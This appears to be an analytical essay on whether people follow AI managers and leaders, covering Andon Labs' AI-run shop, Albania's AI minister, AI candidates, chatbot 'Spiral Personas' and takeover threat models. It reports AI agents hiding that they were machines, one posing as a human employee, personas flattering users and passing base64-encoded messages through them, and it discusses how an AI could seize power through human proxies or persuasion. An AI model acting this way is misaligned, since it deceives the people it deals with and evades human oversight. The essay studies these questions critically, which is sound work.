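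Platforms can direct workers in ways they like better. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a randomised experiment with delivery riders recruited from one of the largest riders' unions in Asia. The researcher Nakyung Kyung found that a "collaborative" form of algorithmic control increased riders' earnings and made the work more rewarding in itself. Because the riders earned more, the result doesn't show that they would have cooperated with the algorithm without the extra money.

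### When the machine's answer is the default

Employees are less free than drivers to ignore a machine. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, five of whom used systems that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or recommended decisions. These five could follow the system's output without explanation but had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director said that their team usually went along with the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others.

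At one multinational chain, workers seemed to follow the system mostly because human supervisors enforced it. A crew member said that someone came in once a week to check that the staff were following it. Another said that the staff obeyed for a while after such visits and then went back to doing what they wanted. A supply chain analyst was frustrated by colleagues who ignored the system, because their choices disrupted everyone else's work.

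The system had also replaced some of the conversations in which workers used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. Crew members could see that the same person always got the same station, but they couldn't find out why or argue about it. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a machine can coordinate a workplace while making workers less willing to cooperate.

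In the banks that Lee and colleagues studied, the machine approved or refused loans and a human told the customer the decision. One banker complained of having to explain refusals that she hadn't made and didn't understand. She was almost a human proxy, though she never pretended that the decision was hers.

### Andon Market

While platforms give software narrow powers over millions of people, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gave an AI agent broad powers over a shop with two or three employees. According to Observer, its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. They told Luna to run the shop at a profit. The shop, called Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

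Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and did the hiring. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying that Luna posted job listings within five minutes of starting. Luna turned down applicants with degrees in computer science and physics because they had no retail experience, and offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed by phone. Petersson said that humans had helped sign the lease and get permits.

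Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the employees greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna sends them instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Andon Labs reviews the messages. Andon Labs is also their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company wrote in its launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone.

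In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, the agent says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults a board about broken tools and strategic uncertainties. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but the shop's results support it, because founders who overruled every decision they disliked would probably have stopped some of the ones that lost money.

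Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that the shop run by Luna, an AI agent, had lost $62,000 after four months. Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, which would account for $25,000 to $33,000 of the loss. Setting up and stocking the shop may explain much of the rest. Luna approved every request for time off, including some at such short notice that the shop had to close. It also offered to send one worker an advance through a payment service on which it had no account, and posted an employee's salary where the other staff could see it.

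The staff seem to have liked working there. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). But another, Kaia Rivera, told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things, and that an AI boss with no humans around wouldn't work.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a similar agent, Mona, and Willison (2026) relays the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". They openly made fun of Mona but kept working for it, as people do under many human managers.

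### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a human employee. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company said that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had done this before, but admitted that "we had to remind her to act".

The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook before hiring anyone. Under its rules, according to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further lateness led to dismissal. But Luna lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

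An Andon Labs employee eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the employee then told Luna that the worker had already had warnings, and Luna agreed to dismissal after further prompting. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

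Other accounts differ on how Luna had treated the lateness until then. Stan and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. Entrepreneur reports that Luna responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". The numbers are compatible, because the 27 covers all the staff and the 17 covers only one worker, but the descriptions of Luna's manner are hard to reconcile. The company concedes in its post that weeks went by before Luna acted, which supports the view that Luna did too little.

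The reports also differ on which model Luna used. Most name Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names the later Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right for different months, because Backlund had said the company would try new models as they came out. TechFeed's date for the opening, April 2025, is wrong.

Andon Labs influenced this decision more than Luna did. It raised the matter, supplied the missing facts and kept prompting after Luna suggested something milder. If Luna had insisted on a warning and the company had accepted that, the case would be better evidence of an AI exercising authority over an employee. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

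### Two days of work and ten years of leadership

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would need, and looks for the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

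METR's figure of sixteen hours is two working days. Luna, which ran on a different model, needed to apply its handbook for months. Someone who leads a movement for ten years works about 20,000 hours, 1,250 times METR's figure.

That comparison makes the gap look wider than it is. Leading a movement consists of thousands of separate tasks, most of them short, and an agent could do them one after another if it kept good notes. Luna's notes were good enough for it to find the rule when someone asked it to look, so a weekly reminder might have prevented the whole problem. Human leaders also forget things, and they rely on secretaries to remind them.

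Even so, a leader has to know when to look up what it has promised. If a machine promises to pay strikers' legal costs, then forgets and nobody reminds it, the strikers are as badly off as if it had cheated them on purpose.

### How people respond to AI managers

People may work just as hard for an AI manager as for a human one, even though they often say they dislike the idea. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a 2024 field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Workers under AI and human managers did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to continue. In a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

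Other studies in the review help explain the disapproval. In five experiments, some with a live manager based on GPT-3, people felt they had lower status when an algorithm managed them, because they took this as a sign that their work was simple. People also found the same supportive message less empathetic when they thought an AI had written it. Feeling undervalued could matter much more to someone deciding whether to join a movement than to someone doing a short paid task.

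Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested what happens when the machine pays less. They paid 382 people to try to make an iron pickaxe in the computer game Minecraft three times, with ten minutes per attempt. After each attempt, a manager graded the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

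| Manager | Average pay per round | Workers' response compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | |
| Human advised by the first AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| First AI, following set rules | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| Second AI, trained on people's ratings of play | 11 cents | Less sense of fairness, less motivation |

The first AI paid workers about 40 per cent less than the human managers did, with no detectable loss in the workers' motivation. When a human graded their work, workers thought the grade was unfair if it was lower than their own estimate and fair if it was higher. Both reactions were weaker under this AI. People may take a machine's low grade less personally, which would make it easier for a firm to underpay them. But a leader's praise also needs to be effective, and these workers seem to have cared less about praise from the machine.

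The workers couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't compare pay or organise a protest, and the job took about 40 minutes. The second AI's results also show that people's tolerance has limits, though it isn't clear whether the workers objected to the lower pay or to how the AI graded them.

How people judge a machine manager depends heavily on what it gives them. In the first experiment in Han, Cui and Yasseri's *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people solved a puzzle in groups, and an AI manager then appeared to choose the best player for a bonus, though the choice was random. The winners rated the AI as fairer, more trustworthy and a better leader than the losers did. Winning or losing affected these ratings much more than whether the researchers had described the AI as competent. But the losers marked the AI down less when it had been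 described as competent, which is useful to a leader who has to disappoint people.

Luna's leniency might not carry over to more important work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked people and 21 language models to assign projects to either a human worker or an AI. When the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, people still tended to choose the human if the human would enjoy the project about 35 points more than the alternative task, on a scale up to 100.

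Most of the models changed their priorities more sharply than people did as the stakes rose. For unimportant projects, 17 of the 21 gave the worker's enjoyment more weight than people did. For important ones, 19 gave accuracy more weight than people did, and in five, enjoyment never overrode accuracy. A model that is lenient when managing minor work could therefore be demanding when the stakes are high.

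### Agents that recruit strangers

Luna first found contractors through Yelp and TaskRabbit and paid them to prepare the shop. It once selected Afghanistan from a menu by mistake while looking for a painter in San Francisco. Its job interviews were more troubling. Backlund told Observer that Luna sometimes chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI. It told a staff member that mentioning this first would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

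Mona went further when it applied for a licence to sell alcohol, posing as an employee of Andon Labs because it expected officials to give priority to a human. Both agents had apparently concluded that people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with a machine, which several experiments have also found. If agents learn to get around this by hiding that they are machines, some of the people they recruit will wrongly believe they are following a human.

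AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which several AI agents with their own computers pursue a goal together while the public watches. In 2025 the agents set out to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They planned an event in a San Francisco park with an open invitation, and about two dozen people came. A human volunteer hosted it. Nobody paid the guests, so in that respect the event is better evidence than Andon Market that people will follow AI agents. But spending an evening in a park takes little commitment, and many guests probably came out of curiosity about an event organised by AI.

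### What paid compliance shows

These cases show that people will take day-to-day instructions from a machine if someone pays them, even if they laugh at it or disapprove of the arrangement. So a machine with enough money could rent buildings, hire staff and get a lot done without anyone believing in it.

However, coordinating large groups through pay alone is expensive. Luna's $100,000 would pay 1,000 people $100 each for one day. Paying a million people at that rate would cost $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year.

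An employee does defer to her boss in something like Simon's sense, because she accepts a range of orders without judging each on its merits. But the staff at Andon Market accepted Luna's orders because Andon Labs had hired them to. If the company had replaced Luna with a human manager, the staff would presumably have taken that manager's orders the same day.

A better test would be a request that the pay doesn't cover, such as asking workers to go to the shop unpaid late at night or at weekends. Luna regularly sent messages at those times, but Entrepreneur mentions them only as a fault.

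Volunteers offer a cleaner comparison because they aren't paid to accept a machine's decisions. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia and sometimes overruled the site's human contributors. It was catching about 70 per cent of the edits identified as vandalism, but contributors still objected to it during weeks of public debate over its approval. Its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. These volunteers were willing to let a machine overrule them, but they first wanted a say in when it could.

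## Machines in public office and at the head of movements

Politics should give a cleaner test than a shop or a delivery platform of whether people will follow a machine, because nobody pays voters to accept its decisions and members of a movement can usually leave. Since 2018, people have presented AI systems as ministers, candidates, party leaders and prophets. The cases differ in what the machine decided, who could overrule it and how many people did what it said.

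### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians find services on the state's website. The government's information technology agency, AKSHI, built it with OpenAI models that Microsoft supplied. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet. According to Tirana Times (2025), its job was to oversee all public procurement, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

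Diella's legal position is weaker than its title implies. Under Albania's constitution, only people eligible to sit in parliament can be ministers. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so Rama holds any authority that comes with the post.

The opposition objected to that arrangement, according to *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* in Albanian Times. When the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament, opposition members protested and the session ended after 25 minutes. The 82 Socialist members present approved the new government without the usual debate. An opposition leader called Diella a façade for theft, and his side challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court.

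*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that, a year later, Diella's procurement role was still in development and no named person was legally responsible for the system. This is hard to reconcile with the decree. Rama may answer for Diella politically, but a firm that lost a contract would still not know whom to sue.

Rama's description had become more modest by then. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly in September that Albania had introduced an AI "instrument" to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes a later video in which the avatar said its task was to "contribute" to reforming procurement. The avatar also claimed more than 3 million interactions with citizens since January 2025, and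 about 20,000 a day for its newest version. These are the government's own figures, and they cover clerical help with official documents.

Rama argued that Diella, as a machine, has no friends or cousins and can't take a bribe, but the people who set the rules for a tender still can. Suppose two firms bid to build a road, and the rules give 70 points for price and 30 for quality. Firm A bids €9 million and has a quality rating of 60 out of 100. Firm B bids €10 million and has a rating of 80. If the cheapest bid gets full marks for price and the other gets proportionally fewer, A wins by 88 points to 87. If the rules instead give 60 points for price and 40 for quality, B wins by 86 to 84. Even if a machine applied the rules correctly, the official who set the points would have decided which firm won.

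This worry is a practical one in Albania, where prosecutors are investigating AKSHI itself over suspected tender rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. That claim goes further than the evidence, because Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists.

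*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the actor Anila Bisha over Diella's use of her face and voice. Bisha had agreed to be the website's assistant but says she never agreed to be a minister. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a Tirana court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but would hear Bisha's claim for €1 million. Bisha said that people in the street now call her Diella and think she is in the government.

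On the evidence so far, Diella is an instrument under the attribution test, because Rama and his officials set its tasks and can change them. The case would look different if Diella awarded a large contract to a firm that Rama did not want to win, and he let the award stand.

### AI candidates and the people on the ballot

In April 2018, posters for the mayoral election in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, showed a silver robot with a woman's features. The legal candidate was Michihito Matsuda, who promised to use AI to analyse the city's data and make policy fairer. His backers included former executives of SoftBank and Google Japan, but he finished last of three candidates.

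AI Steve stood for the British parliament in July 2024, in the constituency of Brighton Pavilion. Steve Endacott, a businessman who chaired the company behind the software, would have taken the seat. Residents could talk to an AI version of him at any hour and suggest policies. A panel of local volunteers would then score the suggestions, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament for those that won majority support. People would therefore have made the decisions, using software to collect and summarise opinions.

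Victor Miller went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same summer. He promised to let a chatbot called VIC, built on OpenAI's technology, make the decisions while he did the things that required a person. Miller was offering to be a human proxy, and he was unusually open about it. During the campaign, OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to rebuild it. If Miller had won, a company in another state could have shut down the mayor's decision-maker without voters having a say.

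| Candidate | Election | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, April 2018 | 4,013 | 9.3% |
| AI Steve | Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | 179 | 0.3% |
| Victor Miller and VIC | Cheyenne mayoral primary, August 2024 | 327 | 3.0% |

Some of Matsuda's respectable share probably came from protest votes, because a voter in Tama who disliked the sitting mayor had only two alternatives. None of the three results shows how people would treat a well-funded AI candidate from a major party.

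More recent attempts have kept the same structure. The Japanese party Path to Rebirth won no seats in two elections in 2025, after which its founder resigned. His successor, a doctoral student called Koki Okumura, announced that an AI would lead the party with his assistance. He said it would decide how to divide resources among the members but would not dictate their political activities. In Colombia's congressional elections of March 2026, an avatar called Gaitana campaigned for a seat reserved for indigenous people, again through human candidates.

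A party that used AI without offering it as a leader did much better. Team Mirai, founded by the Japanese engineer Takahiro Anno, uses AI to answer voters' questions and gather their suggestions. It received about 1.5 million votes in the upper house election of July 2025 and won one seat, which Anno took. He had many advantages besides his software, including a strong result in the previous year's election for governor of Tokyo, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a human in charge.

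### What people tell pollsters

AI politicians have had far more support in surveys than in the elections. In January 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to the respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of British respondents were against the idea. Three quarters of Chinese respondents supported it, and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

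Americans don't seem to have warmed to it since. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About six in ten said it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Large majorities would accept at least a small role for it in forecasting the weather or detecting financial crime. The two surveys used different questions, so the similar percentages can't show that opinion hasn't changed.

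At most 31 per cent of the British sample supported giving seats to an AI in 2021, but AI Steve won about a hundredth of that share in Brighton three years later. Part of the gap has causes unrelated to AI. Little-known independents rarely win many votes in British elections, and a supporter of AI in parliament may still have preferred the Green candidate's policies. Voting for AI Steve also meant giving up the chance to influence who won, while answering a survey required no such sacrifice.

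The 2021 question also combined fewer politicians with more AI, so someone who was merely tired of politicians could say yes. A question that named a specific AI system and the company able to alter it would be a better guide to how people might vote.

### Sensay Island

Dan Thomson, who founded the AI company Sensay, says he acquired an island in the Philippines in 2025. He declared it a micronation, a self-proclaimed country that no other state recognises, and gave it a government of chatbots modelled on historical figures such as Winston Churchill, Eleanor Roosevelt and Marcus Aurelius. McBride found that the island's only resident was a groundskeeper (*He declared a new country governed by AI*, CNN, June 2026).

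Under the island's constitution, online residents submit proposals. The chatbots give their views, review one another's arguments and vote, and people then carry out the decision. In Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025), Thomson said he stayed out of these decisions to minimise bias. In one early vote, Churchill won a place on the council over Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. No Filipino was on the council, and Thomson said the idea of including one had not come up.

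A Human Override Assembly of nine elected residents can overturn the chatbot council's decisions, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The island can't fill those seats from its present population, so the assembly will depend on online residents. Thomson hoped to begin the experiment with them in summer 2026 and launch the full residency programme in 2027.

Thomson says about 12,000 people have registered an interest in becoming residents. Some are curious about the technology, and others told the project that they were fed up with corrupt politicians. Registering is even easier than voting for AI Steve, and it doesn't commit anyone to obeying the council. Thomson admitted that it was hard to find an impartial person willing to "follow every decision to the letter". He proposes giving the AI its own bank cards so that it can hire contractors, which would make the island another case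 of paid compliance.

Alondra Nelson of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI told McBride that a country set up by one founder and one company was "deeply anti-democratic". Thomson replied that residents could nominate a replacement for any member of the council, even Stalin. That could change who sits on the council, but the company would still run the software behind every member. McBride couldn't confirm that Thomson holds a lease on the island, and the provincial government did not respond to CNN.

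### Truth Terminal

In 2024 Truth Terminal, an AI system with an account on the social network X, helped create a market worth a billion dollars. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, had trained it partly on conversations in which chatbots invented a joke religion around an obscene internet meme. The account promoted this religion and asked for money, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

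That October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, named after the meme, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. The following month the total value of the coins passed $1 billion. By the end of 2025 the price had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

A coin like this produces no income, so it is worth only what the next buyer will pay. Buyers have to guess what other people will do, and a public endorsement gives them all the same hint. Truth Terminal's endorsement could therefore make the coin a focal point even for buyers who thought its religion was nonsense. It probably helped that Truth Terminal was a machine, since that made the coin stand out from thousands of others.

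The account endorsed the coin and people bought it, but we can only guess how many bought because of the endorsement and how many because the price was already rising. Most buyers presumably wanted a profit and would have ignored a request to hold the coins at a loss, so few of them were followers in the sense used here.

Ayrey has said that he approved the account's posts before they went out. If he would have blocked an endorsement he disliked, he led the buyers, in so far as anyone did. But the machine had some latitude if he would have let almost anything through for the sake of the experiment. We can't tell from his approvals alone which was true.

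### Chatbot personas and their users

In the spring of 2025, posts began to spread on Reddit in which users announced that their chatbot had "awakened" and shared long mystical texts it had written about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes going through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, and calls the characters that the chatbots adopted "Spiral Personas".

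She describes a typical case in stages, though the order and timing varied. In April a user reports an awakening, usually with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. In May the user posts a manifesto on the persona's behalf. By June the pair have a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights, or "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. By July the AI is writing almost everything the account posts. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

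The posts, shared vocabulary and seeds are documented, because they were public. Lopez also tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for. Other parts of her account are inferences. She judged from people's posts that most would not have started such projects on their own, and that drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. She had no comparison group, and her search missed people who kept their conversations private. She gives no count of confirmed cases, so nobody knows how many people took part.

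Lopez calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs while getting those users to spread more personas. One commenter on the post objected that many users probably believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble, so publishing its writings might be misguided kindness rather than a kind of infection. Lopez answered that good motives don't make the relationship any less parasitic, and that the chatbots had also flattered people into feeling important. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict, which is a sensible question because the comparison has so far been mostly descriptive.

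The best evidence that the chatbots had a common aim is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things, but a common source explains this at least as well. Some users were upset to find other people publishing what they had taken for their own private insights, which suggests that they hadn't copied the themes from one another. Nearly all the cases began with the same model, however, and a model that answers similar questions in similar ways will give thousands of people the same spirals even if it has no aim.

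Users also contributed a good deal. In the few full conversations that Lopez found, people had often begun with a seed, so they were already asking for an awakening. Personas that opposed the spiral ideas seemed to be repeating their users' opinions. Some personas wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, but each tended to invent its own, and Lopez found the plans silly. She was unsure how far there was a coherent ideology. The most likely reading is that the model supplied most of the themes, and the users believed the themes mattered and spread them. There is no good evidence that the chatbots shared a plan.

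Researchers could test this by having people with different beliefs talk to the same model without seeds. If spirals appeared in conversations with bored sceptics, the model would be the main source.

These groups still came closer to following a machine than voters in Brighton did. Users worked unpaid, sometimes for months, on projects a chatbot had proposed. But each user followed a separate persona, and no persona directed the others. OpenAI could weaken the groups by withdrawing the model, as it did for a few days in August, but it couldn't end them. Some users had moved their personas to other companies' models, and Lopez found new cases that seemed to have started after the withdrawal.

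Users also campaigned to get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within days for paying customers. Lopez wonders whether the model caused this on purpose. But many customers liked the model and complained when it disappeared, which is enough to explain the campaign without a machine directing it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

The most striking episode Lopez describes involved very few people. Two personas were exchanging messages through their users when they switched to base64, a code that looks like random letters until it is decoded. The users apparently kept passing the messages along. Unlike Herbert Simon's subordinate, who knows what he has been told to do, these users may not have known what the messages said. When Lopez decoded them, she found a commitment to non-violence and the preservation of life.

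## Whether an AI could gain power by leading people

AI candidates and chatbot personas have gained very little power so far. A more capable system might gain much more, and it might do so by leading people rather than by building weapons or robots. For that to happen, four claims would have to be true:

1. Whoever directs large groups of people has most of the available power.
2. Single human beings have come to direct such groups from small beginnings.
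3. An AI could do what those people did, either openly or through a human proxy.
4. Nobody would stop it in time.

If all of these are true of the same AI at once, it could take over a country while people did all the fighting, building and administration. To an onlooker, this might look like one group of people defeating another.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, supports the second claim with the examples of three commanders who overcame much larger powers. He warns that he isn't a historian.

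| Commander | His own troops | What he set out to take | Local help | Plague or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500, later 1,000 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by 1521 | Smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Both |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 | Key ports around the Indian Ocean | Rivals of his opponents | Neither |

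Spaniards made up only between about one in 200 and one in 80 of the army that attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The rest were local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. Cortés won by getting other people to fight beside him, so his case is relevant to leadership as well as to war. But his main allies, the Tlaxcalans, had their own rulers and an old quarrel with the Aztecs, so they may have been using Cortés as much as following him.

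Better weapons helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that they explain the result. He doesn't think 500 local men would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Spanish and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier expeditions. An AI would have no such experience, though he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of it.

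Disease may have mattered more than diplomacy. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. In Mexico, smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but many of the Spaniards were immune. If disease was decisive, these conquests are weak evidence of what a small group can do without an epidemic.

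Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He dropped that limit after reading three long histories of the subject. Afonso is his best counterexample, because he had no plague or civil war to help him and sometimes faced enemies with more cannons than he had.

However, Afonso's success is weaker evidence about leadership. He wanted ports rather than empires, and a commander can hold a port with a fortress and a fleet even if few of its people follow him. Kokotajlo also says that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that year.

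Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes out of many failures, but other Spanish expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico City.

### Luck and ambition

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power by leading people, as Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler did. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they took power, which the essay treats as evidence that they weren't merely lucky.

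Luck still mattered a great deal. In January 1917 Lenin, exiled in Zurich, told an audience that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. By November he was governing Russia. He had spent years preparing for an opportunity, but he didn't create or foresee this one.

The essay replies that an AI could also wait for its opportunity, and that AI may cause a crisis by putting many people out of work. But many other revolutionaries waited too, and most never came to power. The second claim is true, since some people have risen to great power from small beginnings. But these examples can't show how likely an attempt is to succeed, because we hear much more about the people who succeeded.

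### How persuasive an AI would need to be

"Superpersuasion" usually means persuading people better than any human can. The word covers abilities that differ enormously:

| Level | What the persuader can get people to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Buy a car or do a favour |
| Charismatic | Devote their lives to a cause |
| Charismatic on a mass scale | The same, with a separate appeal to each of millions of people |
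| Hypnotic | Some things that they would normally never do |
| Total control | Anything that their bodies can do |

An AI with the charisma of a great human leader might be able to take power. It wouldn't need total control of people's minds, which Lenin and Napoleon didn't have either. Such control is very unlikely, because the AI would have to know the state of a person's brain in great detail and then steer it using only words, sounds and pictures. Even human hypnotists seem to need willing subjects.

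AI systems already persuade strangers better than champion debaters do, at least in text, but nobody has tested whether they can inspire a lifelong commitment. An AI could practise on far more people than any human could, and it could give each follower as much attention as they wanted. People also ask chatbots for advice on their work, health and marriages, so some already treat an AI as an authority.

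On the other hand, charisma seems to depend heavily on the situation. Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant, gained great influence over the last tsar and tsarina of Russia, largely because they believed he could help their son, who had haemophilia. Few other families would have needed him so badly. If a leader's charisma comes partly from the needs of his audience, a thousand copies of him would not each start a movement.

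Leaders also need ways to reach people. Twentieth-century dictators used posters, state-controlled radio and local party offices. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users already has an audience, but only as long as the company that runs it allows.

People tend to follow those who can give them what they want. An employer or a party boss can give them wages, jobs and status, while an AI without money or an official position can offer only companionship and good advice.

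An AI may therefore gain more support by running something well than by speaking well. Suppose an AI system starts running a region's hospitals, and the average wait for an operation falls from ten months to two. Patients would have a better reason to support it than any speech could give them, and it wouldn't need to be more eloquent than a competent official. But this kind of support builds slowly and in public, and it might disappear if waiting times rose again. Being glad of a faster operation also doesn't commit a patient to fighting for the system.

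### Working through a human proxy

An AI wouldn't have to lead openly. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could pick a human proxy and help them take over a nation, or back several people and then concentrate on those who made progress.

Backing several human proxies helps an AI only if each has a reasonable chance of success. If each of 100 proxies independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning national power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would be less than 10 per cent. The proxies' chances wouldn't be independent, because the exposure of one would make people suspicious of the others.

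Kokotajlo imagines a similar case, in which one group of people fights a war against another group that has AI advisers. The group with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

An adviser could gain this kind of influence just by giving good advice for years, because a busy minister will stop checking most of it. Democracies have survived human advisers with private aims, but a human adviser usually serves one politician at a time, while a single AI model could advise a whole cabinet, its civil servants and the opposition. The minister might then ask three people for a second opinion and get the same model's view from all of them.

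An agent behind a proxy doesn't lead the country, because the citizens are following the proxy. The agent has at most one follower, the proxy, and only if he acts on the agent's decisions because the agent made them. The agent may still have a great deal of power, but that power depends on the proxy's continued cooperation.

Proxies have often stopped cooperating. The Spaniards ruled Peru through Manco Inca until he escaped and led a rebellion, which wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The German politician Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933, expecting to control him as vice-chancellor, but seventeen months later Papen was under house arrest. A proxy can also lose his followers. Cortés governed Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor, but its people still rebelled against the Spaniards.

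An AI would have trouble choosing a proxy, because someone ambitious and skilful enough to win national power might well drop a backer who got in his way, while someone who always obeyed would be less likely to win. The AI's position would be stronger if the proxy couldn't govern without it. A president who had spent ten years signing its proposals without reading them might no longer know how to run the country alone.

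One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a looser arrangement, in which a likeable but not necessarily clever AI attracts talented people who are unhappy with the status quo. They come to trust one another through the AI, and they make and carry out ambitious plans on its behalf. This AI is more like General Ludd, the mythical figurehead of the Luddites, than Lenin. It gives people something to gather around, but it leads them only if its decisions determine what they do.

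### Who would stop it

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who believes there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, other traders have already taken the easy profits. Similarly, ambitious people may already have taken the easy routes to power, and they will resist a newcomer. People also notice when something strange is happening and change their behaviour, unlike a computer system with a security flaw.

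The essay answers that this market has failed before, when exceptional politicians appeared in troubled times. Napoleon's career gives some support to both sides. He rose from artillery captain to emperor between 1793 and 1804. An alliance of rival states did stop him, but not until 1815, after the wars had killed millions of people.

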